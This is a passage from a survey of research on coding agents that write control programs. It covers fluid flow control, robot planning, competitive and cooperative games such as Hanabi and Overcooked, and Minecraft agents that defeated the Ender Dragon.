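Wang and colleagues did not include deep RL baselines, because 128 episodes are far too few for those methods to converge. The benchmark therefore compares coding agents with each other and does not measure how they perform relative to deep RL. The agents' scores differed widely on some tasks. On BipedalWalker, the two-legged walking task, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 249, while the other three agents scored below zero.

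### Finding the right numbers

A control program has a structure, such as a sine-wave gait with a steering correction, and constants, such as the height of the wave. Language models are good at proposing structures but have no direct way to calculate the best constants. On the tasks where Wang and colleagues judged tuning to matter most, 61 per cent of GPT-5.5's edits that kept the structure of the code produced a new best program, compared with 38 per cent of its structural edits. Tuning gave the other agents little or no advantage over structural edits.

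*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) uses separate tools to write a program and to tune the numbers in it. A small language model with 7 billion parameters writes the program. Ordinary software then treats every number in it as adjustable. It changes the current values slightly at random, runs the program in simulation, keeps the new values if the score is higher, and repeats this 100 times. The best programs go back to the language model as examples for its next attempt.

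With the same amount of computing time, tuning improved the results on all five tasks. Relative to the scores without tuning, the three walking tasks gained the most:

| Task | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 robot | 34 | 153 |

The maximum score is 1,000 in each case, so the walking programs were still slow. The cheetah ran at 2.5 metres per second but needed to reach 10 for the full reward. Bosio and colleagues did not run a deep RL baseline. All their programs had fewer than 35 lines, but a person may not be able to understand the fitted numbers in them.

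Ahmed and colleagues also combine structures from a language model with numerical optimisation for MuJoCo tasks. *ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark for controllers designed by coding agents, cites earlier work that used this combination to get returns comparable to PPO's in MuJoCo. So at least part of PromptPO's weakness with torques seems to come from badly chosen constants, which a numerical search can improve with little compute.

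### Thirteen problems in fluid flow

The most carefully matched comparison with deep RL comes from fluid dynamics. *Active flow control* means changing how a fluid moves, for example by blowing small jets from a cylinder's surface to reduce drag. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) used 13 simulated flow-control problems, including a sloshing tank, a heated layer of fluid and a turbulent channel. The main coding agent was Codex with GPT-5.5.

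Codex was allowed the same number of simulation steps as the deep RL experiment on the same problem, including steps from tests it abandoned early. The rules also banned trained networks and the use of simulator copies to look ahead, so the programs could not plan the way Weng's Ant does. They had to act on the same sensor readings as the deep RL networks.

Garnier and colleagues compared the best program for each problem with the best of PPO, SAC and a related algorithm, TD3. The programs won on eight problems, tied on two and lost on three. In the turbulent channel, where the controller acts on the fluid along both walls, the program reduced drag by almost 40 per cent and the best network by about 30 per cent. The program applies the same rule at every point on a wall. It calculates how far the local flow, both along the wall and towards or away from it, differs from the average for that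 wall, then multiplies each difference by a constant and combines the two.

One of the program's losses was on a cylinder with a pair of jets, where it scored slightly worse than SAC in the standard 80-step episode. When the same controllers were run for 400 steps, PPO's control became unstable soon after the 80 steps it had trained on, while the program and SAC stayed stable. The program therefore generalised to longer episodes better than PPO, but no better than SAC.

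Some of the programs, both winning and losing, are control rules only in a loose sense. The one for mixing a fluid does not use its sensor readings. It applies one action for 42 steps, another for the next 42, and then returns to the first. The program for a vibrating object in a flow follows a fixed schedule defined by 18 numbers. Both are easy to read, but neither can respond to a disturbance. The cylinder program uses every sensor reading and multiplies each by its own fitted weight, much as a single layer of a neural network does.

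#### More sensors and different agents

Extra information did not help on the cylinder task. Garnier and colleagues gave the coding agent measurements derived from the whole flow field, such as pressure differences and the shape of the wake. The best new program scored −0.33, compared with −0.12 for the original program with ordinary sensors and about 0 for SAC. A program can ignore extra inputs, so the richer observations can't have made good control impossible. They probably gave the agent too many ideas to test within its budget.

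This result comes from one problem, but it bears on whether the programs can scale, because harder tasks usually come with more data. Removing sensors did less harm. In a heated layer of fluid, the programs performed almost as well with 48 readings as with 192, and got much worse only with 12. TD3's performance declined gradually as the number of readings fell.

Scores also depended on the coding agent. On the seven smaller problems, the average normalised scores were 1.13 for Codex, 0.98 for Claude Code with the model Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. If a score of 1 equals the best deep RL score, as the normalisation in the main comparison implies, only Codex beat deep RL on average.

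Codex cost $11.90 per problem and Opus 4.7 cost $12.79, not counting the computing time for the fluid simulations. On the falling-film problem, Fable 5 cost $5.42 and Codex cost $13.95, because Fable 5 used far fewer tokens.

### The falling-film controller

In the falling-film problem, a thin layer of liquid runs down a surface and small disturbances grow into waves. A controller uses five jets to keep the film flat. Each jet has a row of sensors upstream that measure the flow rate, where 1 means undisturbed flow. A wave keeps moving between when the sensors detect it and when the controller reacts, so the controller has to time its response.

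Codex's program reduces each row of readings to four numbers:

- μ is the average reading minus 1, or how much extra liquid is coming.
- s is the last reading minus the first, or the slope of the wave.
- κ is the middle reading minus the average of the two ends, which is positive for a hump.
- ℓ is the last reading minus 1.

It then combines them into one description of the wave's shape (constants rounded here):

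σ = μ − 0.585 s + 0.922 κ − 0.228 ℓ

The program stores σ and uses it 11 steps later. For jet j, counting from 0, the raw command is:

command = −0.348 × σ (from 11 steps ago) × 0.95^j + 0.026

The program limits the command to the range from −1 to 1 and sets it to zero if its size is below 0.05. It then moves the jet 16 per cent of the way from its current setting to the new command.

Suppose a row has three readings, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.2. The average excess μ is 0.2, the slope s is 0.2, the hump κ is 0.3 and the final excess ℓ is 0.2. This gives σ = 0.2 − 0.117 + 0.277 − 0.046, or about 0.314. Eleven steps later, the raw command for the first jet is −0.348 × 0.314 + 0.026, or about −0.083. If the jet was at 0, it moves to −0.013. Three more steps with the same command would bring it halfway to −0.083.

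The program's structure makes physical sense. It measures the shape of the approaching wave, waits roughly as long as the wave takes to reach the jet, and then pushes against the wave. Codex included the delay without being told to, and a specialist could check it against the speed of the waves. Garnier and colleagues warn, however, that the constants are not a physical model of the film.

In their test with ten jets, the program kept its structure and its four measurements, but further search changed its constants. The delay went from 11 steps to 8, the main multiplier from 0.348 to 0.28, and the smoothing from 0.84 to 0.90. The factor of 0.95 became 1.03, so later jets in the row responded more strongly than earlier ones instead of more weakly. After about 500 episodes of adaptation, the program beat the best deep RL result for ten jets. The whole change is visible in these four numbers,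 but the reversal between earlier and later jets would be hard to predict from the physics.

### Moving objects whose positions are known

Robots that handle objects have to decide what to do as well as how to move. Roboticists call this *task and motion planning*. For example, to fetch a block from the back of a shelf, a robot may need to clear the blocks in front, and where it puts them affects which movements are possible later. The usual planners search for a new solution for each instance of a problem, using actions and rules that engineers have written for the task.

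Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, had coding agents write programs for 28 simulated environments of this kind. An agent could run experiments in the simulator but could not read the simulator's source code, and each attempt had a budget of $20. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on 100 new instances without a language model. In the main tests, the program could use only general mathematical libraries, so it counts as a fixed code policy in the strict sense.

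In the 16 environments that had an engineered planner, Codex with GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 95 per cent of instances, Claude Code with Opus 5 on 82 per cent, and the planners on 47 per cent. Astra's programs took half a second of computing time per instance on average, compared with 29 seconds for the planners, and also handled growing numbers of objects better.

The agents did their own calibration. In a task with a robot arm and a shelf, Opus wrote a geometric model of the arm from memory. The simulator did not report the hand's position, so Opus had the arm hold a cube and used the cube's reported position as a marker. By fitting six numbers, it cut the model's typical error from 38.9 millimetres to 1.8.

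Results still varied between attempts. Opus's five programs for the shelf task ranged from complete failure to complete success. One failed because the agent never worked out which shelf the cubes belonged on.

Wrong ideas about the goal also caused failures in a sorting task. Astra's programs assigned cubes to bins by their order in the list of objects, which worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty. When the researchers let the agent read the environment's source code, it found the real rule, and success rose from 43 to 95 per cent.

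The hardest environments involved three-dimensional contact with many small objects. Even Astra's programs succeeded only 14 per cent of the time at scooping and pouring, and 3 per cent in the simpler of two sweeping tasks. In the other sweeping task, the best program avoided the difficulty by picking up the cubes one at a time, and it solved every instance.

Merler and colleagues did not compare the programs with deep RL. They also gave every program the exact position, shape and speed of each object, so the results show strong physical reasoning but do not test whether the programs can find objects with a camera.

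### Finding the objects with a camera

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to write programs for seven robot tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object between two arms, while varying the information and functions the programs were given. In the easiest version, the program received the objects' true positions and could call ready-made functions for actions such as grasping. In the next, it relied on neural vision models to locate objects in camera images. The harder versions also replaced the ready-made functions with basic tools, such as one that calculates the joint angles for a given hand position.

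Average success fell at every stage. In the hardest version, none of the models matched human experts, whose programs succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time with the same tools. But the experts could test and debug their programs, while the models had one attempt.

Fu and colleagues then built a stronger system, CaP-Agent0, in which language models check the result of each program and write another if necessary. They compared it on 30 familiar household tasks, with small changes, against π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. When they swapped objects' positions, π0.5 succeeded in 17 to 38 per cent of trials, depending on the group of tasks, and CaP-Agent0 in 12 to 26 per cent. When they changed the instruction to name a different object, π0.5 almost always failed, while CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 14 to 18 per cent.

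CaP-Agent0 handled new instructions better, but neither system was reliable. CaP-Agent0 is also not strictly a code policy, because it needs neural networks for vision and repeatedly calls language models while it runs.

The approach did better on simple tasks with a physical robot. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write better control programs, giving those programs exact object positions during training. On a real arm with a camera, the model's programs then lifted a cube in 84 per cent of 25 trials and stacked cubes in 76 per cent. Programs written by human experts succeeded in 92 and 84 per cent, respectively.

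## Programs that play with and against other agents

The ball in Breakout and the cubes on a robot's table obey fixed laws, so a rule that handles them well will keep working. When a program faces other agents, the best action depends on their strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats an opponent who always plays rock but loses to one who always plays scissors. Agents that share a goal still need to choose compatible actions. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass easily if both step to their own left or both to their own right, but neither can work out alone which side the other will choose.

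In competitive games, code policies have outranked large collections of human-written programs, but the comparisons with deep RL are weak. The comparison is more direct in cooperative games. Code policies worked with unfamiliar partners much better than trained networks did in two of these games, and the result was more mixed in a third.

### Finding a strategy that is hard to beat

A common aim in competitive games is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. A method called Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) approximates an equilibrium by building up a collection of policies:

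1. Play every policy in the collection against every other, and record the average results.
2. Calculate the equilibrium for those results, which says how often to use each policy.
3. Find a new policy that does as well as possible against that mixture. This is called a *best response*.
4. Add the new policy to the collection and start again.

Suppose the collection for a single round of rock-paper-scissors contains only "always rock". The best response is "always paper". The equilibrium between those two is to play paper every time, so the next best response is "always scissors". With all three in the collection, the equilibrium is to use each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that.

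Researchers usually train a neural network for the third step, which can take millions of games. In Code-Space Response Oracles (CSRO), Hennes and colleagues instead have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the best response as a Python program. The model receives the rules and either the current opponents' source code or a plain-language summary of how they play.

Hennes and colleagues tried three versions of this step. In the simplest, they accept the first program the model writes. In *linear refinement*, they test the program against the mixture and, if it loses, prompt the model for a better one, up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve, in which a language model modifies many programs in parallel and the high-scoring ones become the starting points for further changes.

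### Rock-paper-scissors and a small poker game

The first test was a 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors against each of 43 hand-written programs from two international competitions. Random play breaks even on average against any opponent. To do better, a player has to spot patterns in the opponent's moves without becoming predictable. The table shows the average number of rounds won minus rounds lost, the loss against the most damaging opponent, and the difference between the two.

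| Method | Average result | Worst loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO with linear refinement | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Language model choosing every move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| PSRO with deep RL | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

The programs beat the deep RL version of PSRO by a huge margin, but that baseline did far worse than random play would have, so its failure is weak evidence of what deep RL can achieve. Two other methods did better overall than any version of CSRO: contextual regret minimisation, which learns by playing against itself, and a language model that chose every move itself. The language model needed 1,000 calls per match, though, while a finished program needs none.

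AlphaEvolve's programs were the hardest to exploit but won less from weak opponents. Hennes and colleagues attribute the smaller winnings to the method's goal, since weak policies soon drop out of the equilibrium mixture and new programs then gain nothing by exploiting them. Without information about opponents, the programs still averaged 135, but their worst loss rose to 614.

The program with the best average result, 238, would have finished between second and third in the original competition. Hennes and colleagues singled it out for that score, so luck may have helped. It contains 32 predictors that guess the opponent's next move. For example, one treats the opponent's moves as a repeating cycle of five, and another looks up what the opponent usually did after the same three moves. After each round, the program multiplies every predictor's score by 0.985 and adds 1 if the guess was right.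 It then weights each predictor's vote by its score raised to the fifth power and plays the move that beats the winning guess.

A predictor that is always right settles at a score of about 67, and one that is right a third of the time settles at about 22. The program raises scores to the fifth power to get votes, so three times the score gives 243 times as many votes, and a single reliable predictor can outvote all the others. The rules are easy to follow, but a reader would need the previous 499 rounds and a computer to predict the program's 500th move.

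The second test was Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, played for 100 hands at a time. The best program estimates how often its opponent folds and how likely its own hand is to win. It then works out what a raise is worth:

value of a raise = P(fold) × pot + P(call) × expected result if called

Suppose the pot is 4 chips, the opponent folds 90 per cent of the time, and the program expects to lose 5 chips if called. A raise is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5, or 3.1 chips, so the program bluffs. Against an opponent who never folds, the same raise is worth −5, so the program raises only with strong hands.

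CSRO with AlphaEvolve averaged 49.3 against three opponents, compared with 13.3 for PSRO with deep RL and 39.8 for a near-exact equilibrium strategy. Its worst result was a loss of 4.4 to the equilibrium player, while the deep RL version lost 58.4 to the same player. However, the other two opponents were trivial, since one always calls and the other folds whenever it can. An opponent designed to attack the programs might find weaknesses that these three could not.

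Both games are small. Neural-network versions of PSRO have produced some of the best results in StarCraft and a variant of the board game Stratego, but Hennes and colleagues leave open whether CSRO can scale to games like those.

### Twelve games from a student competition

A larger test uses the Tsinghua University Agent Competition, where contestants write programs to play a new game each year. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns 12 of these games and 1,920 archived human programs into a benchmark called AAArena. The games include maze chases, tower defence and battles between armies. Language models' training data presumably contains much less about these games than about Atari games.

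A coding agent receives the rules, the documentation and the source code of the program ranked 40th. It can play 128 matches against opponents of its choice and study the replays. It also has 16 evaluations against the whole pool, each of which returns a rank and an Elo rating. In the Elo system, a player rated 148 points above an opponent should score about 70 per cent against it. The agent's final result is its highest-rated version.

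Yang and colleagues tested seven combinations of a language model and a coding tool. The best, Opus 5.5 with Claude Code, took first place in six of the twelve games, and none of the seven took first place in the other six. In the table, rule length is the number of elements in the rules when they are written in a common formal language.

| Game | Length of rules | Programs in pool | Best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
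| Pacman | 1,127 | 44 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 1,538 | 141 | 1 |
| Rollman | 1,539 | 64 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 1,823 | 112 | 1 |
| AntWar | 2,160 | 114 | 5 |
| LostSpace | 2,297 | 111 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 2,531 | 170 | 1 |
| Generals | 2,683 | 197 | 10 |
| Dorado | 4,241 | 323 | 2 |
| Miracle | 4,391 | 253 | 6 |
| LOTA | 4,513 | 200 | 15 |
| AntWar2 | 6,368 | 191 | 5 |

#### Longer rules or more opponents

Coding agents came first in five of the six games with shorter rules but only one of the six with longer rules. Yang and colleagues link this to the difficulty of turning complex rules into a competitive program. If they are right, the result is evidence against the idea that code policies can scale.

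But the six games with the shortest rules also have the six smallest pools, so the number of opponents would explain the pattern equally well. The pools average 107 programs in the games that agents topped and 213 in the others. The best of 213 programs will usually be stronger than the best of 107, even if the two groups of contestants are equally skilled. Some contestants entered several versions of a program, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

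First place is also a harsh standard. In each of the six games where no agent came first, the best agent's program was rated above at least 93 per cent of the pool. In Dorado, which has the largest pool and some of the longest rules, only one human program was rated higher. The length of the rules is also a poor measure of difficulty. Counted the same way, Go has 501 elements, fewer than any of the 12 games, and chess has 1,551.

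#### What more practice added

The work on Dorado shows how the programs improved. Players mine gold, recruit and upgrade heroes, and try to destroy each other's base. The model GLM-5.3 found that its program still counted dead heroes as miners and sent several heroes to one mine, where their outputs were not added together. Fixing these errors and keeping track of when mines open brought the program to 14th place. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes then took it to third. Some changes, including a switch to four heroes, made the program worse, but the agent went back to its best version each time, and the program finished second.

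Yang and colleagues also tripled GLM-5.3's budget, to 384 matches and 48 full evaluations, in four games where it had not come first. Its rank did not change in Generals (17th) or LOTA (22nd), but rose from 9th to 6th in AntWar2 and from 26th to 19th in Miracle. The gain in Miracle may be luck, because GLM-5.3 reached 15th in that game in another experiment with the original budget and apparently the same settings. In all four games, Opus 5.5 with Claude Code ranked higher on the original budget than GLM-5.3 did on the tripled one, so a better agent helped more than extra practice.

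AAArena's human-written opponents make it more informative than contests in which language models' programs play only each other, such as the standard CodeClash tournament. But Yang and colleagues didn't train deep RL agents for these games, so the results don't measure the performance gap between such agents and the programs. The full evaluations also gave the agents feedback on the same opponents that decided their final rank, so it is unknown how well the programs would do against new opponents.

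### Self-play and cross-play

In a cooperative game, a policy's *self-play* score is what it earns with a copy of itself, and its *cross-play* score is what it earns with a partner that someone else developed separately. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) notes that policies trained separately by self-play are often incompatible. *Zero-shot coordination* is the task of working well with a new partner at the first meeting.

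A small game called Cat & Dog shows how the two scores can differ. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, has to guess which. The pair earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side with no penalty, or remove the wall, which deducts 5 points from the pair's score. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

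The players score 10 every time if both take the light to mean "cat", or if both take it to mean "dog". A policy trained with copies of itself will therefore tend to settle on one of these two codes. A new partner is as likely to use one code as the other, so the light earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 points on average. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, which is less than the light earns in self-play but more than it earns in cross-play.

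#### Failures with older models

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on Cat & Dog and other simple games. Each model wrote a program for both roles in a single pass, with no chance to run it. The researchers explained cross-play in the instructions and asked for programs that would do well at it.

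The programs still did much better in self-play than in cross-play. The models identified removing the wall as an option for Alice but tended to avoid the penalty for it. Many instead chose a code for the light by ordering the two animals and the two light settings, often alphabetically, and pairing them up. One common code put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so turning the light on meant a cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which reverses the code. Even a shared rule of alphabetical order would fail between an English and a German program, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

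In one small card game, alphabetical order worked almost perfectly because all the models matched the letters to the numbers in the same way. Language models can therefore do well in cross-play with each other because of shared habits, which a different kind of partner may not have.

Hayler and colleagues then added a principle to the prompt, telling the models to avoid arbitrary conventions. The programs now removed the wall in Cat & Dog, but the principle helped in only one other game. Newer models were not reliably better. When choosing each move directly instead of writing a program, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

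### Newer coding agents in a shared kitchen

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results with newer models that could test their programs. Each coding agent had two hours to write a policy. It could run self-play games, but it never saw another agent's program and could not read the simulator's source code. Each model wrote six policies in separate sessions, with differently worded instructions. The finished programs then played together without further calls to a language model.

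One test was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. The right dish earns 20 points and the wrong one loses 20. The cooks see only part of the kitchen, and often only one of them knows which recipe to make. The table compares the scores of programs written by GPT-6 Astra with those of networks trained by ordinary self-play, and with the best cross-play score of any learned method.

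| Kitchen | Self-play network: self-play | Self-play network: cross-play | Best learned method: cross-play | Astra: self-play | Astra: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 198 | 191 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 213 | 211 |
| Grounded Simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 138 | 137 |
| Grounded Ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 152 | 150 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 161 | 155 |
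| Test-time Wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 214 | 177 |

The programs and the networks score about equally well when paired with copies of themselves. The networks' scores drop sharply with separately developed partners, while the programs' scores drop only a little, except in the last kitchen.

#### Signals that change during play

In the two Test-time kitchens, the cooks have to work out a shared code while they play. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for Test-time Simple in which the cook who knows the recipe places markers on three counters. A marker on the top counter stands for the first recipe. For the second, the program can mark the middle counter, the bottom one or both. It switches to another of these patterns, at most four times in a game, if the pot stays empty for 20 steps or if the partner starts adding the wrong ingredient after the signal has been in place for 10 steps.

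Another of Fable's programs has to interpret a partner's signals. It keeps 17 hypotheses about what the partner's position and direction mean, including that they mean nothing. After each delivery, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that fitted the result. All of this is written in the code, but what the program does also depends on how its partner behaves.

#### Yokai

The second game, Yokai, is a cooperative memory game in which players look at face-down cards and move them to group matching cards. With nine cards and perfect memory, Astra's programs scored 7.5 in self-play, the same as networks trained with a multi-agent version of PPO. In cross-play, the programs scored 7.3 and the best learned method scored 4.8.

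The networks did far worse in the two harder versions. With nine cards and imperfect memory, the best network scored 0.3, even in self-play. Astra's programs scored 6.5 in cross-play and Fable's scored 6.9. Both beat pairs of people, who averaged 5.7 over 25 games. With 16 cards, a PPO-trained network scored zero, while both models' programs scored 8.0 in cross-play.

#### Better models, testing and prior knowledge

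Chirra and colleagues also had models write programs in a single pass, as Hayler and colleagues had done. Astra's untested programs beat the strongest deep RL method in cross-play in nine of ten settings. Better models therefore account for much of the improvement, although neither group tested the new coding agents on Cat & Dog. Testing also helped, as refined programs had higher cross-play scores than single-pass ones in 25 of 30 comparisons. But programs by GPT-5.6 Luna, a weak model, still scored only 8 in Test-time Simple and 4 in Test-time Wide after two hours of refinement.

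The instructions also affected the results. When Chirra and colleagues asked some agents to maximise self-play scores instead of cross-play scores, the more capable models earned higher self-play scores and had a larger gap between the two, so they were also better at inventing private codes.

Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and no model could draw one correctly, which is some evidence that the models did not know them from training. Chirra and colleagues also designed two new kitchens. In one, Block Grid, a network trained with PPO scored 90 in self-play and 31 in cross-play, while Astra's programs scored 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play. Prior knowledge of the kitchen can't explain that result, although general knowledge of the game may have helped.

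Shared habits are harder to rule out, because programs written by the same model may suit each other for the same reason alphabetical order worked in the small card game. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together, beating the best learned method's cross-play score in the settings tested, but those models learned from much of the same text and may share habits too. None of the tests paired the programs with people, so the best evidence about other kinds of partner comes from Hanabi, where Chirra and colleagues used bots that play in human ways.

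### Hanabi

In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order, and can give each other only a few hints. Experienced players agree on conventions that let a hint mean more than its literal content. In the popular H-group conventions, a hint usually means "play this card", but if it marks the card the partner would discard next as a 5, it means "keep this card".

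Chirra and colleagues paired two-player policies with copies of themselves (self-play), with policies from other runs of the same method (cross-play), with bots trained on human games, and with a bot that follows the H-group conventions. Only some of the coding agents received a description of the conventions.

| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | Human-trained bots | H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
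| PPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| PPO with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's programs | 21.9 | 18.7 | 15.5 | 7.4 |
| Fable's programs | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Fable's programs with conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid network based on Fable's programs | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The best programs score 21.9 in self-play, compared with 24.5 for the best networks. In cross-play, the programs are further behind specialised methods such as off-belief learning, which stops a network from assigning private meanings to its partner's past moves.

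With the H-group bot, however, every network trained without a program's help scored below 6, while Fable's programs scored 20.3 when given a written description of the conventions. The bot scores 21.1 with a copy of itself. The comparison is uneven because the standard networks had no way to use a written description. Fable's programs still scored 14.9 without the description, but the models already knew the conventions fairly well, earning 83 to 89 per cent of the marks on questions about them. The description also made Fable's programs slightly worse with the human-trained bots, which suggests that those bots follow somewhat different conventions.

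#### Why the programs trail in self-play

Chirra and colleagues suggest that the programs fall behind because rules for tracking beliefs over a long game are hard to write. Each hint that a partner gives or chooses not to give changes what a player should believe about hidden cards. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can learn to track these beliefs over billions of steps of play.

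They did not test this explanation directly, and the two-hour limit may also have limited the programs' performance. But refinement raised Astra's cross-play score in Hanabi only from 18.9 for a single-pass program to 19.4, so more of the same kind of testing would probably not close the gap there. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, the same budget raised its score from 5.7 to 7.3.

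#### Training a network to follow a program

The hybrid method trains a recurrent network through self-play while encouraging it to choose the same actions as a program that follows the conventions. The training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_SP + 0.2 × L_CE

L_SP falls as the network's self-play score rises. L_CE is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the action the program would choose in the same position. This term adds about 0.02 to the total loss if p is 0.9 and about 0.92 if p is 0.01. The network can still depart from the program where doing so improves its self-play score enough.

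The hybrids nearly match the best networks in self-play and cross-play, and they have the highest scores with both kinds of bot. A hybrid based on Astra's programs scored 22.0 with the H-group bot, and the one based on Fable's scored 21.7, both higher than the bot's score with a copy of itself. Because the hybrids are neural networks, these results do not show that a code policy can match deep RL in Hanabi.

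Adding players did not widen the gap between programs and networks. Astra's programs with conventions trailed PPO in self-play by 3.0 points with two players and 2.0 with five. When playing with the H-group bot in the five-player game, they scored 20.9, slightly above the hybrid's 20.0.

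## Agents that write new programs while they act

The programs in the cooperative games were complete before play began. In run-time authoring, the language model keeps writing new programs until the task ends. Several research groups have tried this in Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. Players gather wood, stone, iron and diamonds to make better tools, and finish the main quest by killing a monster called the Ender Dragon. In October 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported that four language-model agents had killed the dragon after writing 2,783 programs. The task took more than a day, far longer than an Atari game or a robot simulation. But someone who read all the programs would know little about what the agents would do in another game.

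### Voyager

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe an early agent of this kind, which used GPT-4. It had no fixed goal except to discover as many different things as possible, and it worked in a cycle:

1. GPT-4 receives the player's inventory, health and surroundings, along with a list of the tasks it has completed and failed. It proposes a new task that should not be too hard. This part is called the *automatic curriculum*.
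2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task and runs it in the game.
3. Messages from the game and any errors go back to GPT-4, which revises the program. One program tried to make an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist, and the error message led GPT-4 to make a wooden axe instead.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
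5. A successful program goes into a *skill library*. For each later task, the system finds the five stored programs whose descriptions fit best, and GPT-4 can use them in new code.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It made iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one. Without its skill library, it never made a diamond tool.

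The library also helped in a new world. Starting with an empty inventory, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three attempts and took 36 rounds.

Still, much of Voyager's ability came from outside the stored programs. When Wang and colleagues replaced the curriculum with random tasks, the number of items it found fell by 93 per cent. Removing the copy of GPT-4 that judged success cut the number by 73 per cent.

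### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave their agents much less structure, with no curriculum, skill library or advice about the game. Each of the four players had its own copy of a general-purpose coding agent running Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. The researchers told the agents in one paragraph to defeat the dragon within the normal rules and to share the work however they liked. They also gave the agents general instructions, the same for any environment, to check results, build reusable tools and keep notes in a shared memory.

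#### What the library supplied

Like Voyager, the agents controlled their players through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, and never saw the screen. A program could read the player's position, health and inventory, and the exact blocks and creatures nearby. It could also call ready-made actions such as digging a block, crafting an item or attacking, and a plugin planned walking routes around obstacles.

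The agents therefore didn't have to recognise a tree in an image or steer around it. They also had information that human players lack, including the positions of blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state. The library contained no strategy, so the agents had to decide what to do and in what order.

#### How the run went

Ten minutes into the run, a player called janesick proposed a division of labour in the game's chat. Within a minute, another player, auratian, replied with a different plan. The four players soon settled into roles: gyldenia looked for food and supplies, bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick made iron tools, and auratian prepared a portal to the Nether, a dangerous second dimension.

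The team needed materials from the Nether to make Eyes of Ender, which locate and open the dragon's portal. Bringing back one of these materials took more than six hours, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying twelve units of it.

A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, the underground building that contains the portal. In the eleventh hour, janesick threw eyes from two places and wrote a program that recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds. If P₁ and P₂ are the two starting points and u₁ and u₂ the directions of flight, the stronghold should be where the two lines cross:

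P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

The program solved this for the distances t₁ and t₂. The crossing point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room. On the way there, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. From messages by auratian and janesick, bulicame learned where the eyes were and when they would vanish, and collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

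The portal was open after 13 hours and 17 minutes, and the dragon died 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program. The fight took up most of the time in between. By the time the dragon died, the players had died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes for each player. Human players take a median of 45 hours to finish the main story, though they usually play without three teammates who never need rest.

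The four agents made roughly 24,000 calls to the language model. The calls cost about $520 at introductory list prices and would cost twice as much at standard prices.

#### Limits of the result

Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, so nobody knows how often the same set-up would succeed. The game was on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage. The server restarted six times, and 22 per cent of the programs ended in an error. Gemini 4 Argon had also learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training, so the run tested whether agents could turn that knowledge into working code and teamwork over a long period, not how they would perform in an unfamiliar game.

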